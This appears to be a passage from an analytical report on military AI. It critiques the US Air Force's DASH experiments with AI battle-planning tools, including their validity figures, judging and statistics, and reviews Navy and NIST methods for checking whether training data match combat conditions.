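The earlier research used simulated data. Zhao and Nagy had shown that a program could use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards, to learn to choose and combine event-verb-event rules in a simulated wargame. Zhao and Kendall recommended validation in a more relevant environment as a next step.

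Work on individual stages has continued. In May 2022, Nagy presented an automated umpire that resembles stage 6 and is also meant to advise testers on how much testing an autonomous system needs. The abstract of *Using game theory and machine learning to provide white cell automation support* (2022) describes the umpire's purpose but gives no results. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022), a report that Nagy co-wrote, followed five months later. It presented conceptual designs for automated wargames that would help staffs plan operations and crews choose tactics in real time, and it recommended more research.

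The Marine Corps planned something similar to the first stage. In NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023), an official described games in which a player gives orders as a general and AI moves the tactical units. Replacing the players is harder. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black (2024) reported that learned agents had not yet reached human level in long, complex combat simulations. One obstacle was the rapid growth in the number of possible states, which also limits Nagy's search for weak points.

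AI players may also behave differently from the people they stand in for. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team with an AI team in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The humans repeatedly raised the stakes and changed their priorities, while the AI played defensively and kept nearly the same priorities. One game does not establish a general pattern, but if an AI red team is more cautious than a real opponent, a plan that beats it could fail against people.

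In a call for research proposals reproduced by G2Xchange, the US government says planners still explore only a "vanishingly small fraction" of possible courses of action, and that large labelled datasets for future conflicts do not exist. It asks companies for software that can approximate Nash equilibria in large games where each side has incomplete information. Such software would speed up stage 6, but someone would still have to supply realistic chances of success for each combination of moves.

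Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for comparing staffs with and without AI in every major US wargame that uses it, because senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve plans. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it stands to gain from more such trials. But its proposed comparison would fairly test Nagy's idea if independent umpires judged the plans without knowing which staff had used the software. The Air Force began trying AI planning tools in its own wargames in 2025, including one in July that DefenseScoop covered.

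## US Air Force experiments with AI-made battle plans

The July 2025 wargame was the second in a series that the Air Force calls the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each run, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools and testing them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The series' best-known result came in September 2025, when 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans.

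Each of the 2025 runs covered one step of planning, and in May 2026 the Air Force joined the three steps together.

| Run | Task for the software | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (DASH 1) | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against a target | 5 | US, Canadian |
| July 2025 (DASH 2) | Choose weapons for a target | 7 | US |
| September 2025 (DASH 3) | Build courses of action | 7 | US, Canadian, British |
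| May 2026 (Multi-DASH, or MASH) | All three steps in sequence | 7 | US Air Force and Space Force |
| July 2026 (DASH) | Recommend actions and build courses of action | Not published | US Air Force and Space Force |

In each of the first four runs, one team came from the Air Force and the rest came from companies, most of them unnamed. Officials have published little about how the tools work. Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a Turkish press summary, lists language models, agent-based data platforms and machine learning. One company, Raft, has described its own tool. It took in simulated radar, chat and voice feeds and proposed tasks for friendly aircraft, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*.

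### Faster answers in April and July 2025

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first run. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools. They made decisions seven times faster with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

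The software could have produced three times as many valid solutions by offering three times as many in total, with no larger share of them valid. If a crew offers 20 solutions and the software offers 60, and 80 percent of each set is valid, the crew has 16 valid solutions and the software has 48. The crews also worked without AI first, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. The Air Force could have checked this by having half of them start with the AI tools.

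In July the software had to pick the best available weapon system for each target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes a generic scenario in which blue forces attacked red ones. Besides aircraft, blue had Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber tools. Crews tried the software in 45-minute simulations while developers, often sitting next to them, improved it. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

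Officials have given very different figures for how much faster AI is. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team, said AI produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, AI was about 120 times faster per batch, or 400 times faster per plan. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the process.

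Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, an operator would need about 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, and in practice a crew would look only at the top few. The most important measure is therefore how often those top few are valid, which the Air Force has not published.

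### Plans that ignored the clouds

General Claude told reporters that the AI's plans in the July run "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

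Despite that headline, the software in Claude's example invented nothing, so its plan was not a hallucination in the usual sense. The weapon and the target both existed, but the plan left out the weather, which made them a bad match. A reviewer who checked every statement in the plan against a source would find no error, and would have to think of the weather to reject it.

Claude's remarks are compatible with the official statement that the software was about as accurate as people, since people also make unworkable plans. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate for this run. It said that one company's solutions were valid about 70 percent of the time and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The higher figure is an estimate, and a fix designed around failures on about 20 known problems may help less on new ones. Claude attributed the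 errors partly to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to make fewer errors.

### The comparison in DASH 3

In the September run, crews and software had to produce fuller plans. A bomber strike, for example, might need a route, refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and a way to suppress air defences. Other problems included rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. The crews had one hour.

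Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The human plans were "viable and tactically valid" 48 percent of the time. Ohlund gave a figure of 97 percent for the "best in machine-class solutions", which Breaking Defense confirms was the score of one particular tool. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores.

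Comparing the best tool with a typical crew favours the software, partly because the best of several scores is likely to include some luck. If seven tools each made 30 plans and all had a true validity rate of 90 percent, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one would produce 29 or 30 valid plans, a score of about 97 percent or higher. The Air Force could remove most of this effect by testing the winning tool again on new problems.

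The 48 percent figure is also a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their normal work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their comfort zone and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they knew.

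Still, a real war could put junior airmen in much the same position. The experiment is decent evidence that a tool which retains all 20 pages could be very useful to them, but much weaker evidence that AI plans better than a trained joint staff. Ohlund does not claim that any of the tools could replace human planners, and he said none was ready for operational use.

### Who judged the plans

Henley does not report who decided whether a plan was valid, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from AI. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected data on the operators in July and was a partner again in September. Its researchers may have scored the plans independently of the software companies. But Ohlund's team, which led the experiment and announced its results, has an interest in the programme's success.

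Judges who know the source of a plan may score it differently without meaning to. An officer who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes in its plans, and one who helped design the experiment may overlook them. Blind scoring reduces this risk. Someone outside the judging panel would put all the plans into one format, remove names and timestamps, and shuffle them. Two or more experts would then independently score each plan against written criteria.

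The judges might still recognise AI plans by their wording or length. The organisers could test this by asking the judges to guess who wrote each plan. If half the plans came from AI and the judges guessed right far more than half the time, the blinding failed.

High agreement between judges can also be misleading. Two judges who each approve 90 percent of plans at random will agree on an average of 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the organisers should compare actual agreement with the level expected by chance.

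The criteria for a valid plan could matter as much as the blinding. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. It is unclear whether a plan that still needed a fifth of the work counted as valid. If it did, and a human plan left unfinished at the end of the hour did not, part of the gap between the AI and human results would come from the scoring.

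### How many plans stand behind 97 percent

The Air Force has not said how many plans the judges scored. The following counts are therefore illustrations, chosen to match the published percentages. For a share *p* of *n* independent plans, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence

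| Illustrative count | Share valid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 AI plans | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| 29 of 30 AI plans | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| 12 of 25 human plans | 48% | 30% to 67% |

With 100 plans, a true success rate below 90 percent would be unlikely, but with 30, the tool's true failure rate might be one in six. Even then, the tool's interval lies well above the one for people, so small samples alone probably do not explain the difference between 97 and 48 percent. Sample size matters more to a commander who needs to know whether to expect 3 bad plans in 100 or 17.

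The human count could well be small. If each plan took 19 minutes, a crew could finish only three in the hour.

Even a very large number of plans from the software could leave its success rate uncertain, because plans for the same problem are not independent. If a tool made 300 plans for each of 20 problems and 97 percent succeeded, treating all 6,000 plans as independent would give a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. But if the tool misreads one problem, all 300 plans for it may be wrong. In the extreme case where plans for the same problem always succeed or fail together, the effective sample is 20 problems, and success on 19 of them gives an interval of 76 to 99 percent.

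### Clean data and weather added by hand

Ohlund said the company behind the 97 percent tool had "normalized all the data" in the briefing material, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. A wartime staff would receive reports that are late, contradictory or in the wrong format, and would have less time to fix them. The published accounts of DASH 3 do not mention any deliberate attempt to corrupt or withhold data.

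It is also unclear whether the run tested the fault Claude described after July. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as closed airfields and delays. A tool could handle a closed airfield and still send an infrared-guided weapon into cloud. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of the experiment, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* calls it a key focus.

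Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations". Henley defines these broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but Ohlund presumably meant invented information, since even the best tool produced some invalid plans. The result is encouraging, but how much so depends on how many outputs the team checked. If they checked 100 independent plans and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they checked 30, it could be nearly 10 percent.

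None of the accounts of the 2025 runs describes an opponent that adapted to blue's plans as they unfolded. The July scenario had a red side, but the published scores count valid plans, not battles won. A tactically valid plan can still fail because the enemy expected it, especially if the software keeps proposing the same approach.

### The 2026 runs

The May 2026 run linked tools from different companies, so one tool's output became the next one's input. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, they completed five or six. A week's practice may explain some of that gain, but probably not most of it.

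Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three steps has an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all three will be right about 91 percent of the time. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense. If each of those steps had the same independent 97 percent chance, only about 67 percent of plans would get through all 13 without an error, unless people or other software caught mistakes along the way.

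In May, operators also evaluated the AI, looking for flaws in its reasoning while developers sat directly behind them. This helps developers improve software quickly but is a poor way to measure its performance, because the product changes during the test and the evaluators have helped to shape it. Henley reports that the volume and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week, but gives no validity rate. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

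Another run took place in July; a photograph in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) is dated the 23rd. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during play, which brought this run closer to combat in one respect. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiment focused on game theory and that his team was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". That could mean an opponent who adapts, but Henley does not describe one. She gives no validity rate for this run either.

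### An experiment that would bear on combat

To learn how the tools might perform in a war, the Air Force could stop development before the test begins and use problems that no company has seen. Some crews would plan with AI and others without it, then swap for the next set of problems. The software would also plan without a crew, which would show whether people improve its plans or merely approve them. Half the problems would come with clean data. For the other half, organisers would delete some reports, let others go out of date and add a few false ones.

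Blind judges would score every plan. Crews would then carry out a random sample of the plans in a simulation against a live red team, which could change its tactics after seeing blue's first moves. Umpires with no stake in the software would decide the results.

The organisers should also slip in some plans with known flaws, such as one that uses an infrared-guided weapon under heavy cloud. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time produces too few bad plans to show whether crews would catch them. Henley reports that operators' trust rose steadily during DASH 3, but not whether they became better at telling good plans from bad.

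Such a test need not be very large. The Air Force would need about 86 independent problems with clean data and 86 with damaged data, or 172 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in validity from 97 percent to 85 percent. At July 2025's rate of 20 problems an hour, the software could finish them in about nine hours. Six crews working without AI, at 19 minutes a problem, could divide them up and also finish in about nine hours. Writing 172 problems that are different enough to count as independent would probably take much longer.

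## Measuring whether training data match the battlefield

Developers could find some of a planning tool's problems early by comparing its training data with the conditions they expect in combat. Testing the finished tool on damaged data would show how well it copes, but only after they have chosen the training data. Bruce Nagy, the Navy engineer who later proposed using wargames to train planning software, tried to measure how closely training data match combat conditions. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which oversees the safety of Navy weapons, paid for the work because it doubted that its usual hazard analysis would suit machine-learning software.

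Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior during Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes two measurements of training data. One measures whether the most important inputs are also the most common. The other measures whether the data contain enough examples of the inputs a system normally relies on, compared with its backups.

### A mock programme with delivery robots

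In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) describes trying out the measurements in a "sandbox", a small imitation of a military acquisition programme with its own requirements, design reviews, code and tests. Two robots delivered packages, and a planner chose their routes, taking account of crime, weather and human factors. The data had 17 attributes, the inputs a model learns from, and five classes, one for each stage of a delivery: loading the robots onto a truck, driving, unloading, moving to the address and handing over the package. A random generator produced 15,000 simulations as training data.

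*Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, a set of slides by Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), lists who has a stake in the safety of such software. The slides describe a programme manager who accepts safety risks under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a warfighter who assumes the system is safe. Neither is likely to inspect the training data, so the job falls to safety reviewers, who had no agreed way of doing it.

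In the sandbox, the researchers could make deliberate mistakes and study the effects without endangering anyone. The project could test whether the measurements were workable, but not whether they would make a weapon more reliable in combat, because delivering packages involves no enemy.

### Missing data and sparse data

Data are missing if a source has failed or given an impossible value. In Nagy's example, a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, so the software discards the figure and leaves the speed blank. Data are sparse if the source works but has nothing to report, like a radar with no target in range. Software usually records this as a zero.

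An empty screen on a working radar is evidence that nothing is there, but an empty screen on a broken radar is not. The sandbox software filtered out both readings and passed on no value, so its algorithms could not learn the difference. A filter that drops every zero can also discard real measurements, such as the zero speed of an anchored ship.

In combat it may be impossible to tell sparse data from missing data. When Patriot queried the British Tornado in 2003 and got no answer, the data looked sparse, since a missile would not have answered either. In fact the jet's reply was missing, probably because of a power failure on board. A developer can label every such failure correctly in a simulation and still train a model on a distinction that cannot be made from its sensor data in the field.

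The effects also depend on how the data reach the model. Nagy describes three arrangements:

- Separate sources each supply one or more attributes. For example, a radar gives an aircraft's speed and a radio link gives its identity. One source can fail while another has nothing to report.
- A single source supplies all the attributes, as when one photograph shows a vehicle's turret, gun and tracks.
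- A system combines the two, for example by using a radar, a radio link and a camera. Nagy considers this the hardest to reproduce realistically in training data.

If the attributes come from separate sources, software can drop a faulty value and use the rest, but blur in a photograph may damage every attribute at once. Nagy suggests training a second algorithm on the features still recognisable in blurred images and using it when the first algorithm's confidence falls below a threshold. This would not have helped with the Air Force's target recogniser, because its confidence stayed at 90 percent while it was mostly wrong.

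### Primary and secondary attributes

Nagy divides attributes into groups to prepare a model for lost inputs. The model relies on primary attributes in normal operation and uses secondary attributes as backups. A tank recogniser might use the shape of the turret and gun as primary attributes, and tracks in the ground or nearby vehicles as secondary ones. Some training examples should lack primary attributes so that the model learns to manage with the others.

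The right number of training examples with missing inputs depends on how often sources fail. Suppose a model has five primary sources, and each works 95 percent of the time independently of the others. All five will be available about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). If jamming and damage reduce each source's availability to 70 percent, all five will be available only about 17 percent of the time. A model trained almost entirely on complete inputs would then operate mostly in conditions that were rare in its training data.

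Nagy wants the requirements to specify the share of damaged examples rather than leave it to the developer or to chance. Someone still has to estimate how often sources will fail in a war, and an enemy will try to make that estimate wrong.

### The Training Set Alignment Test

Nagy's first measurement, the Training Set Alignment Test, compares how much each attribute matters to the mission with how often it occurs in the training data. Before anyone produces the data, the project team grades each attribute by importance, giving the most important the highest grade. Developers later count how often each attribute occurs in the data and grade it again by frequency. The test scores how closely the two sets of grades match, up to 100 percent. Nagy calls scores below 25 percent extremely poor and recommends rejecting anything below 50 percent.

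He describes the calculation as similar to a matched filter in signal processing, which multiplies two signals point by point and adds up the products. The following formula fits that description, but it is a reconstruction. With *a* for an attribute's importance grade and *b* for its frequency grade:

score = 100 × Σ(a × b) / Σ(a²)

Suppose a model identifies aircraft from five attributes:

| Attribute | Importance grade (a) | Frequency grade (b) | a × b | a² |
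|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Altitude | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Reply to identification query | 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Heading | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Size on radar | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 53 | 55 |

The score is 53/55, or 96 percent, because the two rankings differ only by swaps between neighbours.

In 2021, Nagy reported a score of 80 percent, which he called high, for the loading class in the sandbox. An example for the same class in his 2022 paper scores 8.3 out of 10. In that paper, he suggests that a score above 5, or even above 7.5, might be a reasonable expectation for a project.

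These scores are less impressive if the reconstruction is right. Reversing the frequency grades in the example, so that the most important attribute is the rarest, gives 35/55, or 64 percent. For *n* attributes graded from *n* down to 1, a completely reversed ranking scores

(n + 2) / (2n + 1)

Data with exactly the wrong priorities would score 57 percent for 10 attributes and 54 percent for 17. That score stays above 50 percent however many attributes there are, so the data would pass Nagy's minimum. A score can fall below 50 percent only if important attributes are so rare that they drop off the list of the most frequent ones and get no grade.

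Even random rankings would score 79 percent on average with ten attributes, as in the loading class, and more than a quarter of them would score at least 83 percent. Users of the test can check for this problem by shuffling the frequency grades a few hundred times and comparing the resulting scores with the real one. Alternatively, they could use an ordinary rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averages 0 for random ones and is −1 for reversed ones. The aircraft example would score 0.8 by that measure.

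A more basic problem, which a better formula would not solve, is that the most important information may be scarce in war. If speed is the best clue to an aircraft's identity, an enemy has good reason to jam the radar that measures it. Training data that reflected the jamming would contain fewer speed readings and get a lower score. The test therefore measures whether the data match the developers' priorities, which may differ from the information available on the battlefield.

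In the sandbox, the researchers generated the data from an experimental design that specified which attributes mattered most, so a high score there mainly shows that the data match the design. The test would be more informative on data collected in the field, where nobody controls how often each attribute appears.

### Source to Attribute Ratios

Nagy's second measurement, Source to Attribute Ratios, uses two fractions for each class:

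σ = primary attributes / all attributes

δ = training examples of primary attributes / all training examples

The loading class had five primary and five secondary attributes, so σ is 5/10, or 0.5. Nagy does not give the class's δ, but if the class had 3,000 training examples and 2,000 counted as primary, δ would be about 0.67. Nagy suggests about the same balance in a similar case, with twice as many simulations of primary attributes as of secondary ones.

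The project then plots the class on a ten-by-ten grid, with σ on the horizontal axis and δ on the vertical. Each square has a colour that determines how much evidence the developer must supply:

| Zone | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable | Data for each group of attributes, success rates and the alignment score |
| Yellow | Borderline | The same, plus reasons why the model can still handle the unexpected |
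| Red | Outside the expected limits | All of the above, plus a plan to supervise or monitor the model when something unexpected happens |

Two of the sandbox's five classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red. Nagy doesn't report whether the model performed worse on the red class than on the green ones. That comparison would have been the most direct test of the method.

The developer chooses the zone boundaries, so a class could move from red to yellow just because someone recoloured a square. Nagy limits this risk by having the project justify the colours in its requirements and check them when it reviews the system's architecture. Both steps come before the measurement, which would make it harder for a developer to change the boundaries to improve a disappointing result. An independent reviewer should still approve the boundaries.

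The definition of δ is also ambiguous, because most examples contain both primary and secondary attributes. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 examples contain only primary attributes, 1,400 contain mostly primary ones, and 1,000 contain mostly secondary ones with a few primary. Then δ is 0.2 if only pure examples count, 0.67 if a majority of primary attributes is enough, and 1 if a single one is enough. A contract that used the ratio would have to specify which examples count.

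Nagy adds, as rules of thumb, that primary attributes should have more examples than secondary ones, that every group should appear in the data, and that a group with less than 5 percent of the attributes should probably join another. He also warns against counting related attributes separately. For example, a smile moves both corners of the mouth, so a face recogniser that treats each corner as an attribute counts the same evidence twice.

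### How many combinations the simulations could cover

Nagy argues that developers have to set priorities because they cannot simulate everything. He counts 9,580 combinations of attributes that could be present across the five classes, without considering the values each attribute could take. However, the entries in his table add up to 9,331 and appear to count many combinations more than once. The entries for the loading class fit a method that chooses some primary attributes, then fills the other places from all the remaining attributes. Under that method, the set of all five primary attributes is counted 26 times.

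Counting each set once leaves 226 combinations for the loading class and 1,483 for all five classes, so the 15,000 simulations could supply about ten examples of each combination. Nagy's conclusion still holds after this correction, though, because attributes also take different values. If each attribute in the loading class had just three possible values, the 226 combinations would become almost 55,000.

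### Combinatorial coverage

Researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have adapted a method from software testing to measure combinations of attributes. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, illustrates the need with a car camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A training set could contain thousands of white trucks and thousands of bright skies but never the two together. Nagy's alignment test would miss that gap because it counts attributes one at a time.

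Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid combinations that appear at least once in the data. Take a set of images that vary in four conditions:

- weather: clear, rain or snow
- light: day or night
- terrain: desert, forest or town
- camera angle: side, oblique or overhead

There are 45 possible pairs of values (6 + 9 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 9). If the set has no snowy images and no overhead images taken at night, it lacks the eight pairs that involve snow and the pair that combines overhead view with night. It therefore covers 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80 percent. A tester who saw only that percentage would not know that eight of the nine gaps come from the lack of snowy images, so the list of missing pairs is more useful than the score.

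Data that cover every pair of conditions still leave out some of the 81 combinations of three conditions in this example. Kuhn and colleagues mention a car whose sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. Testers can also measure coverage of triples, but they need more data to cover them all.

Coverage also ignores how often each combination appears. Nine well-chosen images could cover all 45 pairs, but no one could train a reliable recogniser on so few. Conventional software often fails every time it receives a particular combination of inputs, so a single test can reveal the fault. But as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out, a model learns from repetition, and one appearance of a combination may not affect its behaviour. They therefore developed measures that also account for frequency.

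### Coverage and accuracy on rotated digits

The best evidence that coverage relates to accuracy comes from an experiment with handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and where another neural network placed it on a map of similar-looking images. For each rotation, they compared the pairs of factor values in the upright and rotated images.

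| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

As accuracy fell, the share of upright pairs absent from the rotated images rose steadily. This supports Cody and colleagues against critics who had claimed that coverage has no relation to error on natural inputs. But a commander would usually want to know how much of what the model meets in the field was absent from its training. That share, shown in the last column, stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent.

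The missing pairs were more useful for identifying difficult images. At 45 degrees, the model correctly recognised 49 percent of images whose pairs had all appeared in the upright data, but only 18 percent of those with at least one new pair. The model still often failed on images with no new pairs. At 90 degrees, these made up 68 percent of the images, and the model recognised only 21 percent of them.

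The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map of similar-looking images, the relation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation hardly affects the other three factors. They knew they would rotate the digits, so they could include a factor that rotation affects. Armed forces can do the same for snow or overhead views, but nobody knows which factor to include for a decoy that the enemy has not yet built.

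### Data readiness tools

Newer tools are meant to assess more broadly whether data are fit to use. In DSIAC Journal (2025), the Air Force intelligence officer Christina Hayhurst and two co-writers propose one for commanders of uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft. Commanders would rate the data behind each aircraft's electronic-warfare software as high, medium or low risk on seven criteria: security, trust, architecture, understanding, accessibility, visibility and interoperability.

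Most of these criteria concern how the Air Force stores, labels and shares its data. Under the proposal, data get a low-risk rating for security if their encryption can resist quantum computers, and for trust if their labels follow Pentagon guidance. For visibility, only systems that connect the data to the operator's brain get that rating. A well-labelled, encrypted collection of desert images could therefore get good ratings on most of the criteria and still be useless for training AI to operate in snow.

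The tool's rating for "understanding" comes closest to addressing whether training data match the battlefield. It covers how well the aircraft interprets its surroundings, including whether it can recognise false signals. The risk is rated high if only AI checks the aircraft's performance, medium if experts at home do, and low if experts deployed near the fighting do. Experts near the front could notice new enemy signals sooner, but what they find does not affect the rating. The article does not report a trial of the tool.

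Other tools measure the data themselves. *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023) describes work for the US Army's weapons developers on data readiness levels and quality measures. The measures include the accuracy of values and labels, the share of unique examples, the balance between classes, and completeness (how few values are missing).

That definition of completeness conflicts with Nagy's advice that some training examples should lack attributes, because some battlefield inputs will lack them too. Each such example would lower the completeness score. A developer who filled in or deleted the incomplete examples would raise the score but make the data less realistic. A project could avoid this by scoring accidental gaps separately from deliberate ones.

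Software can also compare two datasets without anyone choosing the factors. DataEval's *How to measure train and test dataset divergence* explains a measure that is 0 when two datasets have approximately the same distribution and 1 when they are completely separable. DataEval's documentation suggests using this measure to track how far operational data drift from earlier data.

A high divergence is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that accuracy has fallen. For example, a new camera that gives every image a slight tint might make the datasets easy to tell apart without affecting how well a model recognises tanks. Divergence can also be low when there is a serious problem, such as a new decoy that appears in only 1 image in 100. The comparison also requires data from where the model will be used, which may not exist until the fighting starts.

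### What simulated data leave out

Armed forces lack data from future wars, so they simulate much of what they need. Nagy (2022) recommends that a training set contain at least tens of thousands of variations, with fifty or more of each hand-written scenario. Simulation makes this practical. It also supplies correct labels, because the program can record what it puts in each example.

Simulated data, however, may be too clean. Nagy names unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. Noise such as blur is particularly hard to imitate when one attribute has to appear in several related images, because the blur must be consistent across them. Simulations also leave out detail. If a program describes every altitude above some threshold as "high", a model cannot learn to distinguish an aircraft just above the threshold from one far above it.

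Nagy recommends random variation to prepare models for events nobody has predicted. This helps with new combinations of familiar things, but a generator can vary only what its programmers included. Suppose a simulation represents jamming as the loss of a satellite-navigation signal. However many times it runs, it will never produce a jammer that sends false positions instead. Its data could still score perfectly on alignment and coverage, because the developers' list of conditions would omit false positions too.

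Testing on data from the same simulator would not reveal that gap either. If real data are scarce, Nagy suggests training the model on simulated data and reserving all the real data for testing. That is probably the best use of a small sample, because a few hundred real examples can do little to train a large model but can show whether what it learned in simulation carries over to real data.

Adding variety to training data can also make a recogniser easier to fool. Nagy compares this to training a phone to recognise its owner in a headband. The owner can unlock the phone more easily, but someone else may be able to as well. He advises developers to analyse this trade-off, since an enemy could exploit a recogniser that accepts too many variations of a friendly vehicle.

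### Whether any measure predicts performance in the field

No published study appears to show that any of these measures predicts how well a military model performs in the field. Nagy says his sandbox "proved that quality and quantity of training data can be assessed", but he does not compare his scores with the accuracy of the trained models. Coverage has better support, including the digits experiment. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) also presents it as a way to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another.

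In their 2025 pilot study, however, Lanus and colleagues made some combinations of attributes more common than others in an open dataset, then trained several standard algorithms on it. The imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking the importance of attributes also failed to predict which imbalances would matter. Nagy's importance grades come from the needs of the mission, not from those methods, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the most important attributes should be the most common.

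Evidence from medicine also casts doubt on measures that count training examples. *One-hot news*, a study of models that predict how pairs of drugs work together, tested whether the models made smaller errors on drugs and cells that appeared more often in the training data. The counts explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in squared error. Drug data differ greatly from sensor data, and the analysis looked only for a straight-line relationship, so counts may matter more elsewhere. But developers should check that counts predict errors before treating them as evidence of safety.

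The Navy could run such a check fairly cheaply. It could assemble 20 training sets with different alignment, ratio and coverage scores, train the same kind of model on each, and test all 20 models on recordings from an exercise that no developer had seen. Some recordings should include jamming and failed sensors. If a measure were unrelated to accuracy, its correlation with the 20 results would be above 0.44 or below -0.44 only about 5 percent of the time.

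A useful measure would also have to predict the results better than the models' accuracy on data held back from training, which developers already calculate. Repeating the comparison with combat footage, such as the footage Ukraine has collected, would show whether a measure that works in an exercise also works in war.

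## Writing data and evidence requirements into contracts

The Navy can score a contractor's training data by any of these measures only if the contractor has to share it. If the contract doesn't mention the data, the contractor may later refuse to hand it over, ask a high price or no longer have it. The Navy would then have little leverage, because a rival company might have to collect its own data from scratch. The best time to ask for the data is while several companies are still competing for the work.

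Browne and Bailey treat contract clauses on performance and data rights as part of a system's readiness. They warn that without such clauses, a military could get stuck with a model it can neither inspect nor update.

### How the data requirements list works

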